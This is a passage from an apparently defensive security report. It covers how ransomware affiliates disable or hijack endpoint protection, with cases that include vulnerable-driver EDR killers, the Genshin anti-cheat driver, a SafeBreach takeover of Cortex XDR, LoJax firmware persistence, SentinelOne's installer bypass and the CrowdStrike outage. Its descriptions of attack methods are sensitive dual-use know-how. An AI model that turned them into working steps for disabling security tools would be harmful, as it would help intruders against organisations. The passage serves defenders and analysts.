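- 54 relied on flawed drivers. The intruder installs a genuine driver with a known flaw and uses the flaw to act inside the kernel. The 54 tools used only 35 drivers between them, some of which came from security vendors.
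- 15 were anti-rootkit programs or other free software. An anti-rootkit program needs deep privileges to remove malware that resists removal, and it can use the same privileges to end a security program.
- 7 were scripts that mostly issued ordinary administrative commands.

These groups add up to 76, which leaves about a dozen tools unaccounted for. They may belong to two other kinds of killer that ESET describes without giving numbers. One kind uses a malicious driver that criminals have signed with stolen certificates. The other, a small but growing class, works outside the kernel and freezes the security program or cuts it off from its server instead of shutting it down.

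The study counts tools, not attacks, so a killer that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared in a hundred intrusions. ESET also relies on its own investigations and on telemetry, the data its products send back from customers' machines, so it can't count a killer that neither detected. Even a tool that ESET finds may have been in use for some time. Criminals were using one killer by 23 January 2026, according to ESET, nearly eight weeks before another security company, Huntress, described it publicly.

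### Why criminals buy a separate tool

With a separate killer, criminals don't have to disguise each new version of their ransomware. It also suits how gangs divide the work. Operators write the ransomware and rent it to affiliates, typically for a monthly fee or 5–20% of the ransom. The affiliates break into victims' networks and, in most gangs, choose their own killers. If a killer stops working, an affiliate can replace it without waiting for new ransomware.

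Attackers can easily find replacements. ESET says most adapt published demonstration code and usually leave the driver exploit unchanged. Some closed gangs write their own tools. Other attackers buy them on criminal markets, at advertised prices ranging from hundreds to thousands of dollars, and some sellers provide video demonstrations. ESET knew of no published code behind 24 of the 54 driver-based killers and thinks their developers wrote them from scratch. It also suspects that AI helped to write some recent ones.

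The market for tools that shut down security software is indirect evidence that the software's resistance stops casual interference. Criminals would be unlikely to pay for such a tool if an administrator's ordinary commands still ended the protection. ESET now associates simple shutdown scripts mostly with low-skilled attackers.

### The Gentlemen and other reports from 2026

In March, ESET knew of only one gang whose operators had supplied affiliates with a killer of their own, and that gang had closed. By June it had found another, the Gentlemen, which emerged in late 2025 and lets affiliates keep 90% of each ransom. ESET's *Killing me gently* (2026) describes the operators' collection of killers, which includes at least eight versions of one they built themselves and three tools from elsewhere. A leak of the gang's internal data in May 2026 confirmed what ESET had suspected since February.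 With these tools supplied, the gang's affiliates no longer need the skill to write a killer or the contacts to buy one.

In a statement about the research, ESET (2026) said that the Gentlemen gang often starts using a newly published driver exploit within days. Defenders have only that long to block the driver. *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group Uses GentleKiller Tool to Exploit Driver Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports that the gang had claimed more than 504 victims by late June.

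The gang's main killer looks for more than 400 programs by name. ESET, with some help from AI, matched them to 48 security products. The Center for Internet Security warns that Qilin's killer can neutralise more than 300 products, but the same briefing describes a list of more than 300 driver names. One product may have several drivers, so the number of products may be lower. Such lists show which products the criminals want to stop, but not how often they succeed.

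Other security companies agree that switching protection off has become routine. *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Halcyon calls it standard operating procedure among ransomware groups. Kaspersky's *State of ransomware in 2026* (2026) describes it as a planned and repeatable phase of an attack. Both companies sell defences against ransomware, and neither description is a measured rate. Kaspersky also reports that more gangs now steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything, perhaps partly to avoid quick detection. Those gangs may have less need to switch protection off.

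### What a certificate covers

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the tester knows about every attempt, including those that fail. AV-Comparatives, which tests security software, runs one for tamper protection and explains the method in *Anti-Tampering Certification ESET PROTECT Elite Cloud* (2025). The testers log in to a Windows 11 machine with administrator privileges or higher. They then try to end or suspend the product's programs, stop its services, change its settings, delete its files, uninstall it, disable its drivers and interrupt its connection to the update service.

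To pass, a product has to withstand every attempt. It fails if the testers end one of its main processes even briefly, whether or not that makes the computer less safe. This is a strict standard, since some products can lose a process and keep protecting the machine.

Nine products took part in AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Tampering Certification Test 2025* (2025), and three failed. The six that passed came from Bitdefender, ESET, Fortinet, Kaspersky, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. AV-Comparatives did not name the other three, but told their vendors how the testers had tampered with them so that the vendors could improve the products. Customers therefore can't tell whether a product missing from the list failed or never took part.

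Vendors apply to take part in the AV-Comparatives test, so one that expects to fail can stay away. They also choose the settings. ESET turned almost everything on and set it to the maximum, and AV-Comparatives warns that a product might not have passed with other settings. An ordinary customer, such as a town council, may use less strict ones. Microsoft says its protections against tampering are on by default for Defender for Endpoint customers, but the Center for Internet Security warns that this isn't true of every product and that organisations sometimes disable such features by accident during installation. In the test's favour, Kaspersky points out that vendors don't know the methods of attack in advance.

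The test's most important limit is that the testers never tried to gain write access to the kernel. Most of the killers that ESET sorted by method go through it. Microsoft's announcement of its pass accurately mentions attempts to disable kernel components, but the testers made those attempts from outside the kernel. The test also excluded physical access, Safe Mode and the product's web console. However, AV-Comparatives did not switch on some Windows protections that might have made an attacker's work harder.

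A pass is therefore strong evidence that a well-configured product can resist an administrator who uses ordinary means, but much weaker evidence that it can resist an intruder who brings a flawed driver. ESET's product passed, but its programs are still on the Gentlemen's list of targets.

### The nearest thing to a success rate

Neither ESET's count nor a certificate gives the share of attempts that succeed. The nearest figure comes from the incident responders at Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, whom organisations call in after an attack. Cisco Talos' *2024 Year in Review* (2025) divides their ransomware cases into four groups:

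| What happened to the security software | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The attackers disabled it | 48% |
| The attackers tried to disable it and failed | 4% |
| The responders could not determine what happened | 17% |
| The attackers did not try | 31% |

The review's summary says that attackers who tried to switch protection off were "almost always succeeding", while the full version says they succeeded nearly 50% of the time (Cisco Talos, 2025). Both descriptions seem to rest on the same data, but the lower figure, 48%, is a share of all cases, including those in which nobody tried. Among cases with a known attempt and outcome, attackers succeeded in 48 of 52, or about 92%.

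The undetermined cases make the success rate less certain. It would fall to 48 out of 69 (about 70%) if all of them were failed attempts, and rise to 65 out of 69 (about 94%) if all of them were successful. Even 70% is too high for anyone to expect tamper protection to defeat a ransomware crew.

But the cases aren't a fair sample of all attacks. An organisation whose software stopped the intruders quickly had less reason to call for help, so the true success rate is probably lower. Cisco Talos also blames poor configuration, because in many successful attacks the customer had set its security software only to report malicious activity, not block it. Better settings might have changed the outcome with the same product. The figures are also getting old, although Cisco Talos' *From the field to the report and back again*, which advises incident responders and draws on the following year's review,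 still refers to the 2024 success rate.

Cisco Talos' responders also see attacks that end before encryption. The company's *Stopping ransomware before it starts* reports that customers' security software blocked or quarantined malicious programs in more than 10% of cases. That figure includes malicious programs other than EDR killers, but it shows that the software sometimes stops attackers who would otherwise have gone further.

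### What a failed attempt costs the attacker

Each of these cases may involve several attempts. ESET found that the Warlock gang routinely uses more than one killer in an intrusion and has recently used dozens. If each killer had a one in five chance of working, independent of the others, an intruder with ten of them would succeed about 89% of the time. Real killers often share drivers, so their chances aren't independent, but a product can still be disabled after blocking most of the tools used against it.

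Warlock's persistence also suggests that resistance delays attackers, since a gang whose first tool always worked would have little reason to carry dozens. Attempts to disable protection can also disrupt the attack itself. *Akira Affiliate Crashes Ransomware After Attempting EDR Evasion* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a case from Huntress in which a criminal's efforts against the endpoint protection broke their own ransomware.

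None of these sources measures how long the delay lasts, and its value depends on whether someone is watching. Halcyon reports that in some attacks two gangs went from the first breach to ransomware in under an hour. In the cases Sophos studied for *Nowhere, man* (2026), attackers released 88% of the ransomware outside the victims' business hours. Ten extra minutes may be enough for a company with a night shift to respond, but they do little for a council whose only technician is asleep.

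### Blocking flawed drivers

Most tools that kill security software need a flawed driver, so the obvious defence is to stop Windows from loading it. Microsoft maintains a list of vulnerable drivers for this purpose. Kaspersky says turning the list on is critical, and the Center for Internet Security advises organisations to check that it is on and up to date.

The Center doubts that blocking can keep up, because academic researchers have identified more than 900 vulnerable signed drivers. ESET's figures are more encouraging, since the killers it tracked used only 35. Blocking those 35 would stop most known killers from using their usual method. However, criminals can often switch a killer to another driver with few changes, so defenders would have to keep adding drivers to the blocklist.

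Blocking has other limits. Some of these drivers belong to software that businesses still use, and an aggressive block could stop it from working. ESET also cites research by Check Point, another security company, which found that criminals had made more than 2,500 variants of one flawed driver without invalidating its signature. A blocklist that matches only exact copies would miss them. In another case, attackers used a driver whose certificate had expired and been revoked.

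Even a successful block of the driver comes late in the attack. ESET says that an affiliate who tries to install it is typically seconds away from starting encryption. If the driver doesn't load, the affiliate tries another tool.

### Acting before the intruder becomes an administrator

An intruder normally needs administrator privileges to install a driver, so defenders gain more by intervening before the intruder gets them. Kaspersky recommends giving each account only the access its user needs. For example, the council's technician might read email from an ordinary account.

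Defenders can also watch for the steps attackers take before they run ransomware. Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* recommends monitoring for attempts to gain higher privileges and install drivers. Berry's *Bring Your Own Vulnerable Driver* (SentinelOne, 2026) divides these attacks into four kinds of behaviour that security teams can look for. Monitoring behaviour can also catch EDR killers that use no driver, which a blocklist can't do.

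Defenders often have time to act, but someone has to respond to the warnings. The median intrusion in Sophos's cases lasted three days, although the attackers typically tried to reach the server that manages an organisation's accounts within about three and a half hours. Anvilogic, summarising Cisco Talos's work on attacks that ended before encryption, reports that the two biggest factors were calling in responders quickly and acting at once on security alerts, each accounting for 32% of the cases in which defenders prevented encryption.

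### When a sensor goes quiet

A working security program contacts its server regularly, so if an intruder switches the program off, the server can raise an alarm when the contact stops. The intruder can't delete this evidence of tampering from the victim's machine, and the method works even when the tool used to switch off the program is new.

Computers can stop reporting for innocent reasons. The council's laptops do so every evening when staff close them, and if each one raised an alarm, the technician would soon ignore all the alarms. A file server that stops reporting at three in the morning but keeps sending files is much more suspicious. So are 40 machines that stop reporting within two hours, as happened to the infrastructure operator in July 2026. The council could have such machines cut off from the network automatically, which would be quicker than waking the technician, but a faulty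 update that stopped every sensor from reporting could then take the whole council offline.

A sensor can also stay in contact and still miss the attack, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that a machine is safe. Halcyon's *ROC Star Report* (2026) describes an intruder who took about seven minutes to gain the highest ordinary privileges on a machine and tamper with its endpoint protection, which raised no alerts. Halcyon had a commercial reason to choose this example, because its own product caught the intrusion, but the customer did need a second source of information to detect it.

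Logs can be that second source if the organisation stores them off the device. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026) reports poor logging in 42% of the team's cases that quarter, up from 18% the quarter before. Some organisations had kept their logs only on the affected device, where the attackers deleted them. Cisco Talos recommends sending copies to a central system and keeping them for at least 90 days. Sophos found that some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and a few for 24 hours.

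None of this helps with a machine that never had a sensor. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its 661 cases. Intruders look for these systems, and an intruder who works from one may not need a tool to shut protection off. SANS, which trains security professionals, cites CrowdStrike cases in which attackers touched only one monitored machine during a three-hour attack and did everything else from machines without endpoint protection. In another case, attackers spread ransomware from an unpatched webcam. The council can't install endpoint protection on a webcam, but it can keep a list of every device on its network and watch the traffic from those without a sensor.

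## How attackers turn the protection to their own use

Endpoint protection software can read files across a computer, stop other programs and run commands from a remote console. An intruder may therefore gain more by taking it over than by switching it off. In *capture*, the attacker leaves the protection running and gains its powers, which may include kernel access, resistance to removal and trusted status with other security tools.

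In *EvilEDR*, Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues (2025) studied one form of capture, which they call repurposing to distinguish it from evading a product or tampering with it. They showed that an attacker who controls an EDR program can use its normal remote console to run commands, bring in tools and steal data. On the network, this looks like a legitimate program contacting its vendor's servers. The attacker can also use the program to cut a computer off from the network, and so from the organisation's own security team. They add that defenders can detect and counter all of these uses.

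Attackers can use a security program's protection because Windows grants it based on who signed the program. Windows checks the signature when deciding whether to load a driver or protect a service. The check doesn't cover what the program will do later or who will control it, so anyone who gains control of the program also gets its protection.

Windows would struggle to judge programs by their behavior alone, because security software and malware both delete files and shut down other programs. Whether these actions are harmful depends on the target and on who requested them. The identity check also makes a protected service harder to take over, since an intruder can't simply load unsigned code into it. But the check fails when an attacker finds a way to send commands to a program that has already passed it.

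### A game's driver turned on antivirus software

Trend Micro's *Ransomware Actor Abuses Genshin Impact Anti-Cheat Driver to Kill Antivirus* describes an attack in the last week of July 2022 on an organisation whose endpoint protection was properly configured. The attacker, who already had administrator accounts, installed the kernel driver from *Genshin Impact*'s anti-cheat software and used it to shut down the antivirus programs from inside the kernel. This was the same anti-cheat software that had at first kept running after the game was closed. The driver works without the game, so the attack did not depend on anyone at the organisation playing it.

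The rest of the attack was clumsy. Several attempts to start the encryption failed, but the attacker had already disabled the antivirus software and could keep trying until one worked. The attacker then began spreading the ransomware to other workstations.

The driver was a genuine one from August 2020, and its signature was still valid two years later. A researcher had reported the problem to the game's developer, miHoYo, which, according to Trend Micro, did not accept that it was a vulnerability and provided no fix. A fix would have given only limited protection, because an attacker can install an old copy of the driver. The usual remedy for a malicious driver is to revoke its certificate on the grounds that someone stole the signing key. But nobody seems to have stolen miHoYo's key, and the signature correctly identified the driver's maker.

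The *Genshin* driver may still be in use four years later. ESET reports that the Embargo ransomware gang has switched to a published tool whose name refers to it. Criminals have also used flawed drivers from security companies, including Avast, Baidu and K7 Computing, against other companies' products. Some anti-rootkit programs let anyone who can click through their menus end a protected process, so criminals don't need a flaw.

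An organisation can watch for such a driver. Trend Micro recommends treating its unexpected installation as a strong sign of an intrusion, which would be easy advice for a town council with no reason to have a game's driver on its computers. A lasting repair has to come from Windows, however, and Microsoft has taken two steps:

- It adds drivers with known flaws to its blocklist. The additions described in Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026) include one that some backup programs rely on, and Microsoft warned that those programs might no longer be able to open their disk images. The flaw's catalogue number dates from 2023, so attackers may have had more than two years to use it.
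- It has narrowed the range of signatures that Windows accepts. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains that, since April 2026, Windows no longer trusts by default drivers signed under an older, now expired programme. OSnews quotes a Microsoft announcement that the company will keep a list of exceptions for reputable drivers in wide use.

Both steps reduce the supply of old drivers. They do less about new ones, because a driver can pass Microsoft's current tests and still have a flaw.

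Neither step can deal with a driver that Windows itself needs. *Microsoft Defender's Own Driver Can Be Weaponized to Delete Security Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a demonstration by a researcher at the security company Check Point, who used Defender's Boot Time Removal Tool. Someone with an administrator account can direct this driver to change or delete files with the kernel's privileges. The researcher didn't exploit a software flaw or bring in an outside driver. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft can't blocklist the driver without disrupting Defender.

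Judging the driver by its behavior wouldn't solve this either. Microsoft presumably built it to delete hard-to-remove files when the computer starts, since malware that resists removal may have to be deleted before it can run. Endpoint protection also resists removal, so a tool strong enough to delete that malware can delete endpoint protection too.

### Hostile code inside Cortex XDR

The attackers who used the *Genshin* driver wanted only its access to the kernel. Shmuel Cohen, a researcher at SafeBreach, a company that tests defences by simulating attacks, went further and took over Cortex XDR, Palo Alto Networks' endpoint protection software, while it was running. At a conference in April 2024, he showed what an intruder could do with it.

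SecurityWeek's *Research Shows How Attackers Can Abuse EDR Security Products* reports that Cohen ran ransomware on a computer that Cortex was supposed to protect. He also got his own code to run inside one of the product's processes, with some of the highest privileges Windows offers. Cortex did not detect the code, which could stay on the machine as long as the product did.

Cohen also altered the check on the password that administrators need to uninstall Cortex, which is supposed to keep intruders from removing the product. He could make the check accept any password or reject every one. If it rejected every password and the computer had lost contact with the management server, the owner could no longer uninstall Cortex to get rid of the intruder.

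Palo Alto Networks had about ten months between Cohen's report and SecurityWeek's article, and it sent customers a fix through automatic updates. Its bulletin, *Proof of Concept (PoC) Bypasses Protection Modules in Cortex XDR Agent* (2024), states that the updated product detects and blocks the technique, and that the company knew of no criminal use. It also says that the issue posed no "product vulnerability risk" to customers and that a practical attack would need administrator privileges. Macs and Linux computers were not affected. One old Windows version of the product was affected. It lacks the component that recognises the technique, and the company planned no update for it.

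Palo Alto Networks may not have fixed every weakness by the time Cohen presented the work. *Evil XDR* (2024), cur.at's summary of that week's press coverage, says the company had fixed all but one.

The company's point about administrator privileges is true but not very reassuring, since ransomware crews usually have them by this stage. An administrator's account alone also gives an intruder much less than Cohen obtained, because other security tools could still inspect and remove whatever the intruder installed. Cohen's code ran inside Cortex, with the product's privileges and reputation.

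Cohen's advice to vendors addresses the cause more directly than detecting one technique does. He recommended encrypting and digitally signing the files that tell a product what to detect, because a signature on a program guarantees little if the program takes instructions from unsigned files. He also advised vendors to identify trusted programs by several features that an attacker can't change. Both changes would make the product verify more of what it relies on, leaving an intruder fewer ways to control it.

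### From anti-theft agent to firmware implant

Absolute sold consumers its anti-theft agent, which a laptop's firmware can reinstall, under the name LoJack. Spies want their own software to be just as hard to remove.

ESET's *LoJax* (2018) describes how a hacking group was using altered copies of LoJack's small Windows agent by early 2017 at the latest. ESET calls the group Sednit, but it is also known as Fancy Bear, and the US Justice Department has named it as responsible for breaking into the Democratic National Committee's systems before the 2016 election. All the copies that ESET recovered came from a single version of the agent that Absolute compiled in 2008, with only a few tens of bytes changed. Most of the changes replaced the address of Absolute's server, so the agent reported to the group instead.

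In 2014, researchers published an account of how the agent communicated, which pointed out the weakness behind this. The agent did not check whether the server giving it orders was really Absolute's. Nobody saw attackers make notable use of this until the altered copies appeared. After another security company, Arbor Networks, wrote about the copies in May 2018, Absolute said that recent versions of its agent did not have the weakness. But that didn't stop attackers from bringing a copy from 2008, just as a newer *Genshin* driver would not have stopped anyone from using the old one.

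The altered agent also benefited from LoJack's reputation. Many antivirus vendors had put LoJack on their lists of permitted software, and ESET thinks this made the altered copies less likely to attract attention. Absolute's agent inserted itself into other programs, which ESET describes as common in malware and rare in reputable software. Antivirus products might have flagged the agent for this behavior if LoJack had not been on those lists.

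The group then copied LoJack's method of staying on a machine. ESET found that the group had written a malicious component into the firmware of at least one victim's computer. This component put the altered agent back each time the machine started, even if the owner had reinstalled Windows or replaced the hard drive. ESET knew of no earlier case of this kind of rootkit being found on a victim's machine. The wider campaign mostly targeted government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. The group used the altered agent rarely compared with its other tools. ESET found a couple of machines that had the agent but none of the group's other tools, so the agent may have served as a backup way to regain access.

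The altered agent fits the argument about identity better than the firmware component does, because it inherited the trust that antivirus vendors had given to Absolute's product. The group wrote its own firmware component to do a similar job to Absolute's, rather than taking over the original, and used code leaked from the surveillance company Hacking Team. Hacking Team had developed its own firmware rootkit by then, so LoJack was not the only available model, but LoJack was already evidence that a program could return from the firmware year after year on ordinary laptops.

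Removing the component was much harder than removing ordinary malware. ESET advised rewriting the firmware or else replacing the motherboard, though it did not recommend that the average owner attempt the rewrite. A firmware update might also work if it overwrote the whole affected area.

Preventing this attack depends mainly on the computer's makers. Secure Boot, a feature that checks the software that starts Windows, would not have stopped it, because Secure Boot trusts the firmware that the group had altered. Some Intel processors since 2013 can check the firmware too, and ESET believes that if this check had been set up properly, a victim's computer would not have started. Losing the use of a computer is much less harmful to a spy's target than being spied on through it.

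### An upgrade that left no protection

Even a protected program has to stop for its own installer. Investigators reported in 2025 that a criminal had exploited this exception in an attack.

LevelBlue's *Bring Your Own Installer* describes an attack that the incident response firm Stroz Friedberg investigated. The attacker got into a server through a flaw in one of its applications and gained administrator privileges. The attacker then misused the upgrade process of SentinelOne's endpoint protection, so that neither the old version nor the new one was running, and ran a version of the Babuk ransomware. The investigators found no sign of a malicious or flawed driver, and the attacker used SentinelOne's own validly signed installers.

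This attack was a limited kind of capture, because the attacker gained only the installer's power to stop the product and used it to end the protection. The argument about identity still explains it. The installer really was SentinelOne's, and the product stopped for it as intended, but no one authorized to upgrade the server had requested an upgrade.

The fix was a SentinelOne setting that requires a console administrator to approve upgrades. In tests with the setting turned on, Stroz Friedberg could no longer get past the protection. SentinelOne describes the setting as new, but the investigators' report implies that it existed at the time of the attack and that the victim had not turned it on.

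The same weakness could affect other products, so SentinelOne helped the investigators warn its competitors before the investigators published their findings. Stroz Friedberg knew of no vendor whose product was still exposed when properly configured, but LevelBlue adds that some of the vendors contacted never replied. The *Cybersecurity Advisory* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, therefore suggested that every member firm with EDR software consider asking its provider about the problem.

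Sophos describes a design that does not depend on the customer choosing the right setting. The company says its old components keep working until the new ones have taken over, and its core drivers and services change only when the computer restarts. It also uses its own update system instead of Windows' standard installer. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but the principle is sound, because an intruder gains little by interrupting an upgrade if protection never pauses during it. The drawback is that customers have to restart computers that may be busy.

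### Whether resistance makes capture worse

Attackers can misuse any privileged software, including products that were not built to resist removal. The intruders who erased thousands of Stryker's machines reportedly used a device management service. Sednit's tools for reading and altering firmware used a signed driver from a free hardware utility, and the driver that Microsoft blocked in April 2026 came with backup programs.

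The objection is right about two of the four cases. The attacker who used the *Genshin* driver needed its kernel access and did not benefit from its resistance to removal. One of the attacker's scripts removed the driver before starting the ransomware. In the SentinelOne attack, the owner's problem was that the protection was gone, and nothing prevented the owner from reinstalling it.

Cortex and LoJax are different because the owner would have had trouble getting the intruder out. A technician can uninstall a hijacked backup program as soon as someone notices, but removing a hijacked program that resists administrators means getting past the obstacles the vendor built to stop intruders. Cohen showed that an attacker could make those obstacles permanent by disabling the password. LoJax could survive the replacement of a hard drive because its makers had copied a design meant to defeat thieves.

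An attack on the antivirus program eScan in January 2026 shows how an owner can also lose the vendor's help. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vendor's own update system delivered malware to customers around the world, apparently signed with the vendor's certificate. The malware gave the attackers remote access and blocked further updates, so the vendor couldn't repair the affected computers automatically. Customers had to contact eScan for a manual patch, according to the security company Morphisec, quoted in SecurityWeek.

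eScan's maker told Morphisec that it had isolated the affected servers within an hour and taken its update system offline for more than eight, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise*. But that only protected customers who hadn't yet received the malware. As Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, explains, the malware cut off updates by changing an ordinary Windows file. So eScan's tamper protection didn't cause the lockout. The owners were stuck because the repair had to come through the product that the attackers had captured.

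The extra harm depends on how deep in the computer the resistance is built. An owner can remove a captured program like Cortex by erasing the disk and reinstalling Windows, which might take a few hours for each computer. If the firmware is captured, the owner may have to replace the motherboard. In both cases the owner first has to notice the capture, and a trusted name can delay that for months, as it probably did with the altered LoJack agent.

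These harms are serious, but they seem to be much rarer than the ordinary use of EDR killers. Palo Alto Networks knew of no attack that used Cohen's technique, and Sednit seldom used LoJax. Giving up tamper protection so that attackers can't exploit it would make the more common attack easier. It makes more sense to keep the protection and give the owner a way to remove the program without relying on the program itself. For the council, that could be a clean copy of Windows on a memory stick in a locked drawer, along with recent backups of the council's files. Reinstalling Windows from the stick would remove captured endpoint protection, but not an implant in the firmware.

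## When the protective software itself fails

The memory stick in the council's locked drawer could be just as useful when there is no intruder, because security software has bugs like any other software. A bug in a program that starts early, runs partly in the kernel and blocks most attempts to stop it can leave the owner with fewer ways to fix it than a bug in a word processor.

### Failing safe and failing secure

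A guard *fails safe* if the system it protects stays usable when the guard breaks down, and *fails secure* if the protection holds. An electric lock on an office door fails safe if it unlocks in a power cut, which lets the staff get out but also lets a burglar get in. It fails secure if it stays locked, which keeps the burglar out but may trap the staff.

Endpoint protection raises the same problem whenever it has to approve something. Suppose the program freezes while a clerk is opening a spreadsheet. The operating system can then open every file unchecked, which lets ransomware through, or keep every file closed, which stops the council's work. It can't open only the harmless files, because identifying them was the frozen program's job.

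Apple chose to fail safe. If a security product misses its deadline, macOS ends it and lets the operation go ahead. Riot's Vanguard fails secure, so a player whose copy breaks can't play until it works again. Failing secure is tolerable for a game but would be dangerous for a hospital's computers.

A system can sometimes stay both available and protected when its guard fails, for instance if a second guard takes over at once. The second guard has to be a different product, because one faulty update would break two copies of the same one. An intruder who knows that a guard fails safe has a reason to make it fail. If the guard fails secure instead, a programming error can lose its owner a day's work.

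### A rule with one field too many

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's endpoint protection software, Falcon, accidentally crashed the computers it was protecting. This made them hard to attack, but their owners couldn't use them.

Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each computer, which includes a kernel driver. Between new versions of the sensor, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules so that the sensor can recognise new attacks without new code, and one of these files caused the outage.

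CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of its sensor released that February. This version could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. Each detection rule had 21 fields, and the sensor was supposed to compare them with 21 pieces of information about activity on the computer, but it mistakenly supplied only 20.

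The mismatch did no harm for about five months, because every rule had a wildcard in field 21, the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which specified something other than a wildcard in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of such activity, the sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list and treated what it found there as a memory address. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed.

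CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the error. All 12 of its automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. The tool that checked new rules before release was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor didn't check the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike also released the rules without trying them on a small group of computers first.

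Microsoft's certification didn't catch it either. CrowdStrike submits each new version of the sensor for Microsoft's tests, but those tests use the rule files that exist at the time, so they couldn't cover a rule that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) uses crash reports to confirm that Falcon's driver read memory it shouldn't have. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that an attacker could not have used the bug to gain privileges or run code. CrowdStrike had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it says others reviewed the work.

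Tamper protection did not cause the crash. Nobody was trying to stop the sensor, and the code that failed was reading a detection rule.

### Why the computers crashed at every start

If a word processor crashes, Windows closes it and the user can open it again. Microsoft explains that code in the kernel can't fail and restart this way, so a crash there stops the whole computer.

Restarting the computer didn't help. The faulty file was still on the disk, and Falcon's file-monitoring driver, which loads early, read it and crashed the computer again. Falcon's separate early-launch driver wasn't at fault. It had already unloaded before the crash in the report that Microsoft examined.

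Because the driver started so early, Windows could crash before anyone had time to uninstall Falcon. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* reports that the company soon corrected the file, but a computer had to run long enough to download the correction. Computers that had not received the faulty file were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines, which don't use that file.

The outage crashed 8.5 million PCs, according to *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026). Microsoft's crash reports show fewer because Microsoft collects only a sample, and only from customers who agree to send them. Eric Geller, writing for Cybersecurity Dive in 2026, calls the incident the largest IT outage in history. It disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals, stock markets and emergency services, and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

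### Repairing one machine at a time

A technician can normally repair many computers from a management console, but the console's commands work only if Windows is running on those computers. After the crash, someone usually had to go to each machine, start it in a Windows repair mode and remove the faulty file. This took minutes per computer, but an airline might have thousands of computers in dozens of airports.

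The root-cause analysis does not list tamper protection among the problems that CrowdStrike had to fix. Tamper protection probably did little to slow the repair, because a sensor can defend its files only while it is running, and technicians removed the faulty file when the sensor was not running.

Disk encryption slowed the repair. Many organisations encrypt their laptops so that a thief can't read the data. A technician usually needs a recovery key, a long number that is different for each machine, to open an encrypted disk from the repair tools. If an organisation kept its keys on a server that had also crashed, it had to repair the server first.

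The person making the repair therefore needed physical access to the machine and, if the disk was encrypted, its key. Together, the access and the key worked much like an authorised stop that did not depend on Falcon. Having them is also fairly good evidence that someone is authorised, because an intruder in another country seldom has either.

By the afternoon of 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows sensors in contact with CrowdStrike was about 99% of its level before the update. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so most customers had evidently recovered. But it includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so well over 1% of the crashed machines could still have been down.

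### Staged updates and remote repair

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of the list, and began testing every field with something other than a wildcard. It also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike's most useful change was to release new rules in stages. A rule now goes to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, and CrowdStrike collects data from each group before moving to the next. Customers can also choose when and where to accept new rules. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to one in a hundred of the computers that crashed, and halted the release when they stopped responding, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

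Staging leaves the last group to receive a rule exposed to a new attack for the longest time, and CrowdStrike created these rule files so that it could respond quickly. But a delay of a few hours would usually do little harm, even against the Gentlemen gang, which takes days to adopt a newly published driver exploit. A vendor could also shorten the delay for an attack already under way if it accepted a greater risk of sending out a bad rule.

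Microsoft now requires other vendors to take similar care. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a programme, announced four months after the outage, to make Windows computers less likely to fail and easier to repair. Members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative must release updates gradually, monitor the results and test their plans for responding to an incident. Microsoft has some leverage over these vendors because only members can run protected services.

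Microsoft developed *Quick Machine Recovery* to repair computers that won't start. After repeated crashes, Windows starts a small separate repair system, the Windows Recovery Environment. In a widespread outage, Microsoft can send a fix to the affected machines through that system, so nobody has to visit each one. Microsoft had offered the feature to testers by early April 2025 and planned a general release for that summer. It was to be on by default in the Home edition of Windows 11, but organisations with the Pro and Enterprise editions would have to turn it on themselves.

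Quick Machine Recovery would have suited the July 2024 outage well, because one faulty file broke millions of machines in the same way. It can't do much for a computer without a network connection, or for a fault that affects only one office and that Microsoft never learns of. At its Ignite conference in 2025, Microsoft added tools that let an organisation's staff restore one PC or many, and that they control through Intune, its device management service. Microsoft has also given the recovery environment its own Intune client, so staff can manage a machine whose main copy of Windows is broken.

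These tools can repair a computer without relying on its security program, an option owners lacked when the eScan attackers cut off updates. They also work remotely. In July 2024 someone generally had to be at the machine, which slowed repairs but also kept remote intruders out. The attack on Stryker suggests that a remote repair channel is only as safe as the accounts that control it.

### Moving security products out of the kernel

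Better testing makes a crash less likely, and recovery tools shorten the outage that follows. Microsoft also wants to reduce the damage a faulty security product can do by moving more of the product out of the kernel. It began work on the Windows endpoint security platform in September 2024 and gave selected vendors a private preview in July 2025.

Security products have used their own drivers to monitor activity on a computer and block it. With the new platform, Windows collects information about that activity and passes it to the product, which runs outside the kernel like ordinary apps. The product can then have Windows block an action. Tony Anscombe, ESET's chief security evangelist, explained to Geller that if the product crashes, Windows can restart it without restarting the computer.

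According to Geller's article, the project was still in its early stages. About 100 companies belonged to the Microsoft Virus Initiative, but only a dozen or so were working closely with Microsoft. Microsoft had asked vendors to list every feature they needed to keep. The finished platform had no public release date, and Anscombe expected the work to continue for a long time.

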